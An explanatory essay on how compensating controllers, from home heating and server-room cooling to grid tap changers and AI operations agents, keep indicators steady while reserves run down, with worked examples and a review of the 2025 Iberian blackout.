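# How adaptive compensation hides stress in automated systems, and how evaluators can detect it

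## What compensation is and what operators see

Compensation is the work a system does to keep something steady while conditions change. A heating system burns more fuel when the weather turns cold, the heart beats faster after blood loss, and a web service resends a failed request. The quantity people watch (room temperature, blood pressure, the share of requests that succeed) can stay normal while the system works harder and harder to keep it there. A steady reading can therefore come from a healthy system or from one with almost no spare capacity. This problem is familiar to control engineers, doctors, people who run computer services, and researchers in resilience engineering, the study of how organisations and their machines cope with surprise. These fields use different terms, but the example of a heated house in winter is enough to define a common set.

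### A house in a cold spell

Suppose a house loses 0.25 kilowatts of heat for every degree the inside is warmer than the outside. Its boiler can deliver at most 6 kilowatts, and a thermostat adjusts the boiler to keep the house at 20 °C.

The cold is a *disturbance*, which is anything that pushes a system away from its intended state. The thermostat and boiler together are the *compensator*, meaning any mechanism, program, person or AI agent that acts to cancel the effect of a disturbance. Indoor temperature is the *controlled variable*, the quantity the compensator holds near a target. *Control effort* is how hard the compensator is working, here the boiler's output. *Reserve* is how much more it could do before reaching its limit, and *saturation* is the state of being at that limit.

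| Outside | Heat needed for 20 °C | Boiler output | Spare output | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 3 kW | 3 kW | 3 kW | 20 °C |
| 2 °C | 4.5 kW | 4.5 kW | 1.5 kW | 20 °C |
| −4 °C | 6 kW | 6 kW | 0 kW | 20 °C |
| −10 °C | 7.5 kW | 6 kW | 0 kW | 14 °C |

The hall thermometer reads 20 °C whether it is 8 °C or −4 °C outside, although the boiler's spare output falls from half its capacity to nothing. If someone who reads only the thermometer takes 20 °C to mean that the heating is coping comfortably, the thermometer is *masking* the change, meaning that the indicator stays normal although the condition people use it to judge has worsened. A house with no thermostat and a boiler fixed at 3 kilowatts would stay 12 degrees above the outside temperature, losing a degree indoors for every degree lost outdoors. Its occupants would be uncomfortable much sooner, but they would also have warning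 from the start.

Spare output is a rate, but a reserve can also be a stock, like the oil in the tank. If a litre of oil yields about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, 100 litres last two weeks at 8 °C outside and one week at −4 °C. The two reserves can run out separately. A boiler already at its maximum can't produce more heat even if the tank is full, and it can't produce any once the tank is empty, however much spare output it had.

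### Absorb, move or defer

So far the house has *absorbed* the disturbance by using some of its reserve. The boiler burns more oil and every room stays warm, so the disturbance shows only in the boiler's output and the level in the tank.

A householder can also move the disturbance. On the −10 °C night the boiler cannot keep the whole house at 20 °C, but the hall may stay at its target if someone shuts off the radiator in the spare bedroom. The bedroom then gets colder, and a water pipe there may freeze. This is *displacement*, compensation that protects one part of a system by putting load on another. Organisations do it too. *Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, describes hospital units that keep their own room for manoeuvre by restricting other units or borrowing theirs.

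Or the household can *defer* the disturbance as a backlog, by letting the hot-water cylinder go cold for the evening so that the boiler's whole output reaches the radiators. Reheating a 150-litre cylinder by 40 degrees takes about 7 kilowatt-hours. If the weather eases to 0 °C, the boiler has 1 kilowatt to spare and can clear the backlog in seven hours. The backlog remains if the outside temperature stays at −4 °C, because the boiler then has no spare output. In a computer service, the backlog is usually a queue of requests or jobs that the service has to work through while also handling new ones.

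Real compensators mix all of these, so one kind of measurement can miss the stress they hide. An evaluator could miss a frozen bedroom by metering only the boiler, or a cold hot-water cylinder by measuring only room temperatures.

Compensation is useful, and computer engineers build it in on purpose under the name of fault tolerance. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined fault tolerance in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) as the means to avoid service failures in the presence of faults. The house in the example would be less comfortable without compensation, because its temperature would follow the weather. Compensation becomes dangerous when it uses up a limited resource and nobody reports how much is left. An oil gauge next to the thermometer would remove most of the danger in the example, since the household could order more oil or heat fewer rooms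 before the oil ran out.

Unreported effort also distorts decisions about how much reserve to keep. A landlord who sees 20 °C on every reading of a mild winter may conclude that the boiler is too large and replace it with a smaller one. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) makes this argument about organisations. Systems are generally more brittle than their stakeholders realise, and staff fill the gaps by anticipating bottlenecks and adapting to them. Because the staff succeed, others easily miss that the system needs "graceful extensibility", Woods's term for the capacity to stretch when events go beyond what the designers planned for. Under production pressure, those others then unintentionally cut the resources that this capacity depends on.

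### Two ways a steady number can mislead

An *aggregate indicator* can hide a problem in a way that looks like masking by control, even when no control is involved. It is one number that summarises a whole system, such as average latency (the delay before a service answers) or overall availability. For example, if five rooms of a house are at 21.5 °C and the sixth, a nursery, is at 12.5 °C, the average is exactly 20 °C. The cause may be a stuck valve on one radiator, and the boiler may be running at only half its capacity.

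These situations call for different measurements. When a compensator is actively holding a quantity steady, the reading is accurate everywhere but omits the effort behind it. Measuring the boiler's output reveals that effort, whereas splitting the average temperature by room does not. When an average hides a few badly affected parts, those parts have to be measured directly, for example with a thermometer in the nursery, because the boiler's output doesn't identify them. The two can occur together, as when a householder protects the average by closing off one room.

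Operators of large computer services face the averaging problem because their users differ so much. In *AI in SRE*, an account of operations at Google, Malesevic and Heiser reported that preset alert thresholds work tolerably where uses of a service are fairly uniform, but that a single threshold is hard to define for cloud products with many kinds of workload. With a threshold that suits most customers, an unusual customer can get poor service without triggering an alert. The longer Google white paper behind that account, *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a partial remedy called Detectr, which collects complaints from social media, support tickets and forums, clusters them with a language model, and reports likely outages to the responsible team. According to the white paper, Detectr has been the main route of escalation for many outages and has spared customers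 hundreds of hours of impact in total. Google is reporting on its own tool, but its figures imply that even at a company with unusually thorough monitoring, users sometimes notice failures before they show up in the metrics.

### How compensation ends

Resilience engineering uses the term *decompensation* for what happens at the bottom of the table, the fast decline that follows when a disturbance outgrows the available reserve. The word comes from medicine, where it describes a patient whose body can no longer make up for illness or injury. Woods and Cook, in *Incidents*, described a pattern with two phases. In the first, automated loops compensate for a growing disturbance. In the second, the compensation gives out because the loops cannot sustain it indefinitely, and the system declines.

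In the house, the outside temperature can fall 12 degrees during the opening phase without changing the reading on the hall thermometer. Below −4 °C, the house cools by one degree for every further degree of cooling outside, as an unregulated house would have done from the start. The decline can be steeper if the backlog must be cleared at the same time, because a cold cylinder then needs heat that the boiler can't spare. The disturbance may also damage the compensator. Condensing boilers drain water through a pipe that often runs outdoors, and a hard frost can block the pipe and shut the boiler down, cutting its output from 6 kilowatts to zero.

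The two-phase account is a pattern generalized from cases, and an observer cannot use it alone to predict how long the quiet phase will last. Woods and Cook still concluded from it that incidents are worth seeking out, because they reveal where a system's limits lie and how it behaves near them.

Decompensation is one of three patterns of breakdown that Woods and Matthieu Branlat described in 2011. Another is *working at cross-purposes*, in which people or units each adapt sensibly to their own situation but make the whole system worse. For example, an upstairs tenant who is too hot opens a window, cold air sinks to the hall, and the thermostat runs the boiler harder, which makes the upstairs even hotter. In a more dangerous example from urban firefighting, crews on opposite sides of a building turn their hoses on the same fire and increase the threat to each other. Displacement is closely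 related, since a unit that moves its load elsewhere may be acting reasonably by every measure available to it.

The remaining pattern is *getting stuck in outdated behaviour*, when a system relies too heavily on what worked before. A household that has always switched the heating off overnight to save oil may do the same in the cold spell, when the boiler has too little spare output to warm the house again in the morning. The change in weather is enough to make the habit wrong, even if no reserve has run out. Woods (2025), in a presentation on AI agents, raised the same concern about automation that cannot detect whether its model still matches the world.

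### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, people use "fault", "error" and "failure" almost interchangeably, which makes hidden stress hard to discuss. Avižienis and colleagues define them separately. A *failure* is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error. It is active when it produces an error and dormant until then.

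A worn window seal in the house is a fault, and the heat escaping through the gap is an error. If the leak raises the heat loss from 0.25 to 0.30 kilowatts per degree, the boiler reaches its limit at 0 °C outside instead of −4 °C. On any milder day the hall thermometer still reads 20 °C, and the occupants receive correct service. A blown fuse in the backup electric heater is a dormant fault until somebody needs the heater.

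The scheme accounts for masking by dividing a system's state into an external part, which users can perceive, and an internal part, which they cannot. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the external part. Reserve is usually part of the internal state. The scheme also includes *partial failure*, which leaves a system in a degraded mode such as slow or limited service. The house at 14 °C is in a degraded mode because it is still heated, but not to the promised temperature.

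Their definition of failure also covers a service that meets its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Specifying an average can cause this kind of failure. In the house with the cold nursery, a landlord who promised "an average of 20 °C" has kept the promise, but the promise was inadequate because it did not cover each room.

### What "AI-run infrastructure" means in late 2026

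AI-run infrastructure means, for the deployed systems described here, computing services in which an AI agent can change the running system as well as advise the people who run it. The work belongs to site reliability engineering, or SRE, the discipline Google began over twenty years ago for keeping large services available. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade the agent's independence from L0, where people do everything, to L4:

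- At L1 the agent monitors and investigates, and a person decides and acts.
- At L2 the agent can carry out a change once a person has approved it.
- At L3 it detects, decides and acts alone in specific, well-defined situations.
- At L4 it manages a whole incident, trying another remedy if one does not work, until the service is stable.

"AI-run" fits L3 and L4, and L2 is borderline. Google's own use is mixed. Malesevic and Heiser wrote that its agents investigate incidents and "in some cases" mitigate them autonomously.

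Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reported in August that the company's agent covered more than 3,000 internal services and had processed over 1.5 million incidents, with up to 50% resolved without human intervention. This is a product announcement, and "up to 50%" is a maximum, not an average. It also doesn't specify what counts as resolved, and an agent can clear an alert without repairing the underlying fault. Posts from November 2026 on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page show that each customer's settings determine which of the agent's actions need approval. Amazon's cloud division made a comparable product generally available in March (AWS, 2026).

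Most of the actions open to such an agent are compensating. Google Cloud gives four examples of the standard remedies an agent can choose from: draining traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. Adding capacity absorbs the disturbance by using up reserve. Draining traffic moves it to other machines, which have to take the redirected requests. A restart often defers it; a program that slowly leaks memory will run well for a while and then need restarting again. Only a rollback has a good chance of removing the cause, and only when the recent change it undoes was the cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recognise the dependence on reserve, noting that draining a cell (a group of machines behind a service) may be low-risk in normal conditions and high-risk at a regional peak. At Google, a separate control system checks for available capacity before it carries out the drain.

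These agents add to existing compensators. Malesevic and Heiser state as a principle that AI need not replace operations that conventional automation already handles well, so retries and automatic scaling continue underneath. An agent that starts work when an alert fires handles the problems those compensators could not cancel, and the engineer on call sees what the agent could not cancel either. Malesevic and Heiser expect engineers to have significantly fewer alerts to review, and rightly count this as a benefit. But a team that judges the health of its service by how often it gets called has in effect made that number a controlled variable, which can stay low either because little is going wrong or because the agent is restarting the same program every night.

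## Why a well-controlled indicator says little about the system

Masking like that in the heated house follows from feedback, in which a compensator measures a quantity and acts to correct it. The derivation takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Where the information goes

Let y be the deviation of the controlled variable from its target, d the deviation that the disturbance would cause by itself, and u the control effort. Let g be the effectiveness of that effort, meaning the change in y that one unit of effort produces. In the simplest case the two influences add up:

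y = d + g·u

Suppose the compensator keeps adjusting its effort for as long as it measures any deviation. Engineers call this *integral control*, because the effort at any moment reflects the accumulated sum of past deviations. If the loop is stable, the disturbance constant and the compensator not yet saturated, the loop can come to rest only where y = 0. Setting the left-hand side to zero gives

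u = −d/g

Someone who watches only y therefore learns nothing about the size of d. If the disturbance doubles, y moves for a while and returns to zero, and the effort u doubles. The same happens if the disturbance stays constant and the equipment loses half its effectiveness. Effort depends on the ratio of d to g, so it reflects both changes but can't by itself distinguish a heavier load from weaker equipment.

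W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), treated this loss of information as the mark of a good regulator. In a 1956 passage reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *cybernetics regulation in biological systems selection 7* (2019), he imagines choosing between two water-baths after testing both against similar disturbances. He prefers the one whose temperature record gives no information about the heat and cold that reached it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Regulator* applies the idea to an automatic pilot. If the autopilot is good, the passengers have a smooth flight and cannot know whether it is gusty outside. That smoothness is a good reason to buy the autopilot, but it doesn't help a pilot judge how much more wind the autopilot can handle.

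### A cooling coil that slowly clogs

Suppose a server room needs 60 units of cooling. Air blows over a coil carrying chilled water, and a valve controls the water flow. When the coil is clean, cooling rises in proportion to the valve opening, reaching 100 units when the valve is fully open. Over the months, the coil *fouls*. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), a formal vocabulary of faults in building ventilation, defines fouling as the build-up of sediments and debris on the coil's surface.

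In the notation above, d is 60 and g is minus the full-valve capacity, because cooling lowers the temperature. The valve therefore settles at 60 divided by the capacity. We also assume that each unit of heat the coil does not remove leaves the room 0.4 °C warmer.

| Full-valve capacity | Valve opening | Unused cooling | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40 | on target |
| 80 | 75% | 20 | on target |
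| 65 | 92% | 5 | on target |
| 60 | 100% | 0 | on target |
| 55 | 100% | 0 | 2 °C too warm |

The temperature doesn't change until fouling has taken 40% of the coil's capacity. The valve starts opening earlier, but slowly. Losing the first 20 units of capacity opens it by 15 percentage points, while losing the last 5 units before saturation opens it by 8.

The rows marked "on target" differ in what would happen next. If new servers add 10 units of heat, a clean coil absorbs them with the valve at 70%, but a coil with a capacity of 65 falls 5 units short and the room warms by 2 °C. The thermometers in both rooms gave the same reading the day before.

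This problem is common in real buildings. Veronica, in *Detecting Cooling Coil Fouling Automatically*, noted that fouling wastes appreciable amounts of energy, yet the automation systems then in use did not detect it. Kelly and Bushby (2014), in *Detecting Faults in Building Air Handling Units*, counted it among the hardest faults to detect because the controller compensates and the supply air temperature doesn't change. In their simulations, they could detect fouling by comparing the valve's behavior with a model of a clean coil, but reliably only after fouling had reduced capacity by about 15%.

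### When the sensor is wrong

The clogged coil at least leaves the thermometer telling the truth. A biased sensor is harder to deal with. Suppose it displays m = y + b, where b is a constant error. The compensator can act only on what it measures, so it drives m to zero, and the loop settles at

y = −b and u = −(d + b)/g

When the sensor is biased, the display is exactly on target while the true value is wrong by the full amount of the bias. A more precise controller only holds the wrong value more precisely. Kennaway (2015) writes in *When causation does not imply correlation* that control cannot be any better than the accuracy of the measurement. In his example, a candle placed near a room thermostat fails to warm it, because the furnace cuts back until the thermostat is at its set temperature again, and the rest of the room gets colder.

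Castro, Schein and colleagues (2003), in *Results from Simulation and Laboratory Testing of Air Handling Unit*, produced this fault in real equipment. They took two identical air-handling units and altered the calibration of one so that its supply air sensor read 2.8 °C too high. In winter such a unit cools by mixing in outdoor air, and the faulty one had to mix in more to bring its reading down to the target. Its displayed supply temperature differed from its mixed air temperature by about 5 °C, compared with 2.5 °C in the healthy unit.

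The control signals for the outdoor-air dampers were less revealing. They were nearly the same in both units during the first six hours of the working day, when it was −12 to 0 °C outside, and clearly differed only in the warmer afternoon. The formula explains this because very cold air cools strongly, so g is large and the extra effort b/g caused by the bias is small. Depending on the weather, a fault can therefore be hard to detect from effort too.

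A sensor that reads low can even make the target seem easier to hold than it is. If the server room's thermometer reads 2 °C low, the room settles 2 °C too warm, which takes 5 fewer units of cooling. With a clean coil, the valve then rests at 55% instead of 60%, so the displayed temperature and the valve position both look good to the operator. As the coil fouls, the display also stays on target for longer, until capacity falls below 55 units.

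### Causes without correlations

Feedback also makes it harder to infer causes from operating records. Many methods of inferring causes from observational data assume *Faithfulness*, roughly the principle that a cause and its effect are correlated. The principle can fail if separate influences cancel exactly. In most systems that would be a remarkable coincidence, but a controller produces such cancellation as its normal function. Kennaway therefore argued that control systems violate Faithfulness systematically, and that neither collecting more data nor changing the controller's settings removes the violation.

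He demonstrated this with a simulated integral controller. The disturbance varied smoothly over about a second, and the controller needed about a hundredth of a second to settle. Over 1,000 simulated seconds he obtained these correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and controlled variable | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | yes | 0.043 |
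| Effort and disturbance | no | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats values below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. This controller senses only the controlled variable and has no access to the disturbance, but an analyst who trusted the correlations would conclude that it responds directly to the disturbance and that the controlled variable plays no part.

The correlation of 0.043 between the disturbance and the controlled variable is the fraction of the disturbance's spread that gets past the controller. The controlled variable fluctuated 23.2 times less than the disturbance, and 1/23.2 is 0.043. The correlation equals this fraction because the effort is uncorrelated with the controlled variable. A better controller would make the correlation smaller.

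Measuring most of the disturbance can still leave the controlled variable poorly estimated. Kennaway split the disturbance into a measured part with 90% of the variance and an unmeasured part with the rest. The effort plus the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with the controlled variable, because the spread of the unmeasured part was still about seven times that of the controlled variable.

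His results come from simulations of very simple loops, and he left open how much the effect distorts analyses of real data. In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) used simulations and measurements of proteins in cells to study a related case, *perfect adaptation*, in which a variable responds briefly to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. They showed that it can lead causal discovery algorithms to draw arrows in misleading directions.

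### Peston and Friedman's thermostat

Economists encountered this problem earlier, because governments try to steady national income or prices. Maurice Peston discussed it in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (1972). A *target* is a quantity the government wants to steady, and an *instrument* is something it can set, such as public spending. If the government uses the instrument to offset shocks, the correlation between instrument and target depends on the government's policy as well as on how strongly the instrument works, so a weak correlation is poor evidence that the instrument has little effect.

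The loop equation shows how misleading the correlation between target and instrument can be. The disturbance consists of a part f that the government foresees and a surprise e unrelated to f. If the government offsets all of f, it sets u = −f/g, which leaves y = e. The correlation is then zero, however strongly the instrument affects the target. If the government offsets only half of f, the other half remains in y, and target and instrument are negatively correlated when g is positive. Spending would then tend to be high when income is low, and a policy that works but is too small would look harmful.

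The popular version of this argument is the economist Nick Rowe's retelling, "Milton Friedman's thermostat". In it, as Information Transfer Economics (2017) summarises, a driver holds a car at 100 km/h over hilly country. An observer who cannot see the hills sees the pedal moving while the speed stays constant, and may conclude that the pedal has no effect on speed.

Crediting Friedman with the argument is questionable, because Peston had published on it three decades earlier and Friedman's article contains no warning about correlations. *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003), written for the Wall Street Journal, compares American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of a room with a reasonably good one. Friedman was praising the central bank's performance, but his figures would also illustrate the problem with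 correlations. The money supply grew by 3.2% a year while money was changing hands faster and faster, and by 7.5% a year once that trend reversed, and inflation stayed low throughout. A reader who compared only money and prices over those years might conclude that money hardly affects prices, which is the opposite of what Friedman believed.

Information Transfer Economics rejects the thermostat argument as "not a logically valid argument". That is right if someone uses the steady speed to prove that the pedal works, since a car coasting steadily downhill with a disconnected pedal would leave the same record. But the argument is sound as a warning against concluding from the steady speed that the pedal does not work. Without information about the hills, a record of steady speed and pedal movement cannot show whether the pedal works.

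### The argument and its premises

The conclusion about hidden stress can now be set out in steps:

1. A compensator regulates the indicator.
2. The regulation is effective, so disturbances leave little trace in the indicator.
3. The compensator's reserve is finite.
4. Therefore, a normal indicator does not show how far the system is from failure.

The conclusion is no reason to think that a system with steady readings is in trouble. A normal reading from an accurate sensor also carries some information. In the server room, it implies that the coil can still deliver at least 60 units, but it doesn't show whether the coil's capacity is 60 or 100.

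Whether anything regulates an indicator may not be obvious from outside. Kennaway describes testing for this by disturbing the system in a way that should move the indicator, then checking whether it moves much less than expected while something else changes to oppose the disturbance. An indicator can also return to normal without a dedicated controller. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) discusses a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If the drain narrows, less water flows out at first, but the rising water increases the pressure until outflow matches inflow again. A flow meter on the drainpipe would return to normal while the water stood closer to the rim. By contrast, quantities that nothing holds steady, such as the level in an oil tank, can be good guides to reserve.

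The premise of effective regulation is the most open to challenge, because real control is imperfect and the deviations it leaves carry information. Weinberger points out that even the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulated steam engines and a textbook example of feedback, does not hold speed constant. The engine must run slightly slower under a heavier load, because the governor opens the steam valve further only when the speed drops.

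In the server room, a controller of this kind would set the valve in proportion to the deviation. If it opens the valve by 19 percentage points for every unit of heat left over, the room with a clean coil settles at 1.2 °C above target, with the valve at 57%. After fouling has taken 20 units of capacity, the room settles at about 1.5 °C above target, with the valve at 70%. The temperature has changed, but a 0.3 °C rise is easy to mistake for noise. An integral controller leaves an even smaller change, because its remaining deviation depends on how fast conditions are changing. A coil that fouls over months therefore barely affects the temperature, even when little capacity remains.

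When control is imperfect, statistical analysis can recover more than the thermostat story suggests. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, describes a house whose owner measures the outdoor temperature each morning and adjusts the heating, a little carelessly. An analyst can estimate the effects of outdoor temperature and heating correctly by regressing indoor temperature on both. To do this, the analyst needs a record of the disturbance, which Rowe's observer lacked, and some carelessness from the owner, since only the random errors in the heating separate its effect from that of the weather. If those errors are ten times smaller, the analyst needs about a hundred times as much data for the same precision.

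The speed of recovery is another clue. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes growing evidence that *critical slowing down*, a slower return to normal after small disturbances, can predict when feedback is about to become unstable. The paper adds that this signal alone often cannot pinpoint the moment. In the simple integral loop, recovery time is inversely proportional to g, so a coil with a capacity of 65 takes about 50% longer to recover than a clean one. But if extra servers use up the reserve while the coil stays clean, g does not change, and recovery does not slow until the valve is fully open.

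The easiest premise to defend is that a system's reserve is finite, at least over short periods. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) simulated an inverter, the device that feeds power from solar panels or batteries into the grid, as it lost capacity in steps. A conventional fault-tolerant controller kept the voltage acceptable after the first loss. After the second, the voltage settled at a lower level, then fell below 90% of nominal when the load changed, because the inverter had too little capacity left. The paper's adaptive controller handled the second loss better, so usable reserve depends on the control method as well as the hardware.

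Some compensators can also add capacity. A cloud service can start more machines, and the owner of the server room can have the coil cleaned or install a second one. This raises the limit, but only after a delay, and the existing reserve has to last until then. If fouling removes 2 units of capacity a week and a contractor needs six weeks to clean the coil, the owner must call while at least 12 units are still unused. At that deadline, capacity has fallen to 72, the valve is 83% open, and the temperature is still on target.

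## Where the load goes in power grids and hospitals

In the server room, the compensator holds the temperature steady with the coil's own spare capacity. Many compensators instead protect one part of a system by using up the reserve of another. An evaluator who measures only the protected part can miss the strain, even if they track how hard that part is working.

### What counts as displacement

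Displacement requires three things: a compensator acts to protect one part of a system, that part does better as a result, and another part carries more load or keeps less reserve as a result. Both effects are measured against what would have happened without the action, not against the day before. On the −10 °C night in the heated house, every room would have cooled to 14 °C anyway, so only the spare bedroom's further drop below 14 °C counts as displacement.

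When a power line fails, its current shifts to the remaining lines because of the physics of the network. No compensator is involved, so this isn't adaptive compensation. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, described such a case in *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). A broken wire took a 400-kilovolt (kV) line out of service, generation then fell unexpectedly in one part of the system, and within minutes other parts of the grid were overloaded.

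Masking and displacement can occur separately or together. When a boiler works harder to keep every room at 20 °C, the steady temperature masks the strain, but no room loses heat to another. A householder who shuts off the spare bedroom's radiator and hangs a thermometer on the bedroom door moves the cold to that room without masking it, because the thermometer shows it. If the only thermometer is in the hall, the same action both displaces the cold and masks it.

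Shifting load to another part of the system is often a sensible tradeoff, but it becomes dangerous when the receiving part has little reserve left. The protected part's readings do not show how much reserve remains.

### Load tap changers and voltage collapse

High-voltage transmission networks carry electricity over long distances, and transformers then lower the voltage for the distribution networks that serve customers. A *load tap changer* is a switch that adjusts a transformer's voltage ratio while the transformer stays in service. When the voltage on the customers' side leaves a narrow band, the switch changes the ratio in steps until the voltage returns to that band.

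The side effects of this involve *reactive power*, the part of an alternating power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line supplies a nearly constant amount of reactive power but absorbs an amount that grows with the square of its current. A line therefore lowers the voltage when it is heavily loaded and raises it when it is lightly loaded.

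When a busy transmission line fails, events can unfold as follows:

1. The remaining lines have to carry the power, and the transmission voltage falls. The customers' voltage falls with it.
2. Heaters and many other appliances draw less power at the lower voltage, which relieves the network.
3. After perhaps half a minute, the tap changers begin to step the customers' voltage back up.
4. Demand recovers. Because the transmission voltage is still low, delivering the same power now takes more current than before the failure.
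5. The extra current lowers the transmission voltage further and makes the lines absorb more reactive power.
6. Generators supply that reactive power from their reserves until they reach their limits.

Suppose the load is purely resistive, such as heaters, and the transmission voltage stays at 0.95 of normal. Without tap changing, customers also receive 0.95 of normal voltage, so they draw 0.95 of normal current and about 0.90 of normal power. If the tap changer restores their voltage, they draw normal power again. The transmission network must deliver that power at 0.95 of normal voltage, which takes 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times the normal current. The tap changer therefore raises the transmission current by about 11% and the reactive power that the lines absorb by about 23%.

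The transmission voltage stays at 0.95 only if generators can supply the extra reactive power. A simplified network shows what happens if they can't. A distant power station with constant voltage E feeds a resistive load through two identical lines. Let X be the lines' combined reactance, the opposition to alternating current that comes from their magnetic fields, and let g be the conductance of the load as seen from the transmission side. The power delivered is

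P = g·E² / (1 + g²X²)

Power reaches its maximum, E²/(2X), when g = 1/X. Each tap step intended to raise the customers' voltage increases g. Suppose that customers need 60% of the maximum the two lines can deliver. Losing one line doubles X and halves the maximum, so customers now need 1.2 times what the remaining line can deliver.

| Situation | Customers' voltage | Transmission voltage | Transmission current |
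|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines in service | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One line lost, taps unchanged | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Taps at the best possible setting | 91% | 75% | 112% |
| Taps moved further the same way | 88% | 58% | 132% |

The best tap setting raises customers' voltage by three percentage points and lowers the transmission network's by thirteen. Beyond that setting, each step lowers both voltages, but the controller still measures a low voltage and keeps stepping in the same direction. *Long-term voltage instability* (Van Cutsem, 2019) describes this reversal as the point after which tap changes work backwards.

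A real tap changer has a smaller range than this example needs, but the limits of real generators make the reversal easier to reach. A generator can exceed its continuous reactive output only briefly before a limiter cuts it back to keep its windings from overheating, and the limiter acts sooner when the overload is larger. In one of Van Cutsem's simulations, the limiter of the generator near the load acted about 70 seconds into the run. From then on, the tap changer lowered the voltage it was supposed to restore. He cites an incident in Brittany on 12 January 1987 with the same characteristics.

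*Contribution of distribution network control to voltage stability* (Aristidou, Valverde and Van Cutsem, 2017) simulated a larger grid with 40 detailed distribution networks. After a mild fault, about 112 tap changes brought the distribution voltages back into their bands, and the grid settled. After a severe fault, seven generators reached their limits within 150 seconds, and the system collapsed at about 225 seconds.

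The researchers then used small generators inside the distribution networks to help hold customers' voltage. After the mild fault, this reduced the number of tap changes to 35 and slightly raised the transmission voltages. After the severe fault, the result depended on how the controllers treated the tap changers. Controllers that left much of the voltage correction to the tap changers reacted late, and the system collapsed about 150 seconds later than it did without the controllers. Controllers that ignored the tap changers restored customers' voltage quickly, and the transmission voltages fell much less for the first 150 seconds. But demand also recovered quickly, so the generators faced a heavier load when they reached their limits, and the system collapsed at about 165 seconds. Aristidou and colleagues concluded that this faster control hastened the collapse and made it harder to predict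 from voltages alone.

After an alarm, the controllers stabilised the simulated grid by lowering the target for customers' voltage by 5%, which reduced demand. The tap changers' failure to restore voltage can trigger this alarm. Lowering only the tap changers' target by the same amount was not enough to stabilise the grid. With the fast controllers, lowering the target for customers' voltage also failed if the alarm came later than about 145 seconds, around when the transmission voltages began to collapse.

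### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Tap changers can do similar harm when voltage is too high. When they lower customers' voltage, they can push an already high transmission voltage higher still, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI, an American power research institute, prepared the review for the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa. It examines the April 2025 blackout, Europe's first collapse from excess voltage, which cut off more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises the findings of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, who published their final report in March 2026.

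Beforehand, operators were dealing with oscillations in power, voltage and frequency, which occurred from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. The operators reduced exports to France, reconnected transmission lines inside Spain, and changed the control mode of a direct-current link between the two countries. The oscillations died down. ENTSO-E reports that these measures also raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range.

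Voltage rose because of how lines handle reactive power. If two equal lines share a flow and operators connect a third, the reactive power that the lines absorb falls by a third, while the amount they produce grows by half. By Bialek's count, the operators reconnected ten 400 kV lines. Cutting exports also reduced the load on the lines. The operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand.

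The collapse took less than 90 seconds. The table combines ENTSO-E's figures for the three large trips (automatic disconnections) with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Smaller wind and solar units cut output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Net demand in distribution networks rises | about 317 MW |
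| 12:32:57 | Transformer near Granada trips, cutting off its generators | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses | |

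A Spanish rule required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the local voltage. Each loss of generation therefore reduced absorption and raised the voltage, which made further overvoltage trips more likely. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that, at a typical setting, the initial 500-megawatt reduction cut absorption by about 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power. The Granada trip cut it by another 165.

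At the time of the Granada trip, the transmission voltage was 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that applied in most of Europe. But the protection that operated was measuring voltage on the lower-voltage side of the transformer. If the transformer's taps had been set to give 235 kV on that side at a transmission voltage of 400 kV, they would have given about 245.5 kV at 417.9 kV, just above the 245 kV that Spanish procedures allowed on the lower-voltage network. Tap changers typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step, so they cannot keep up with a fast rise in voltage.

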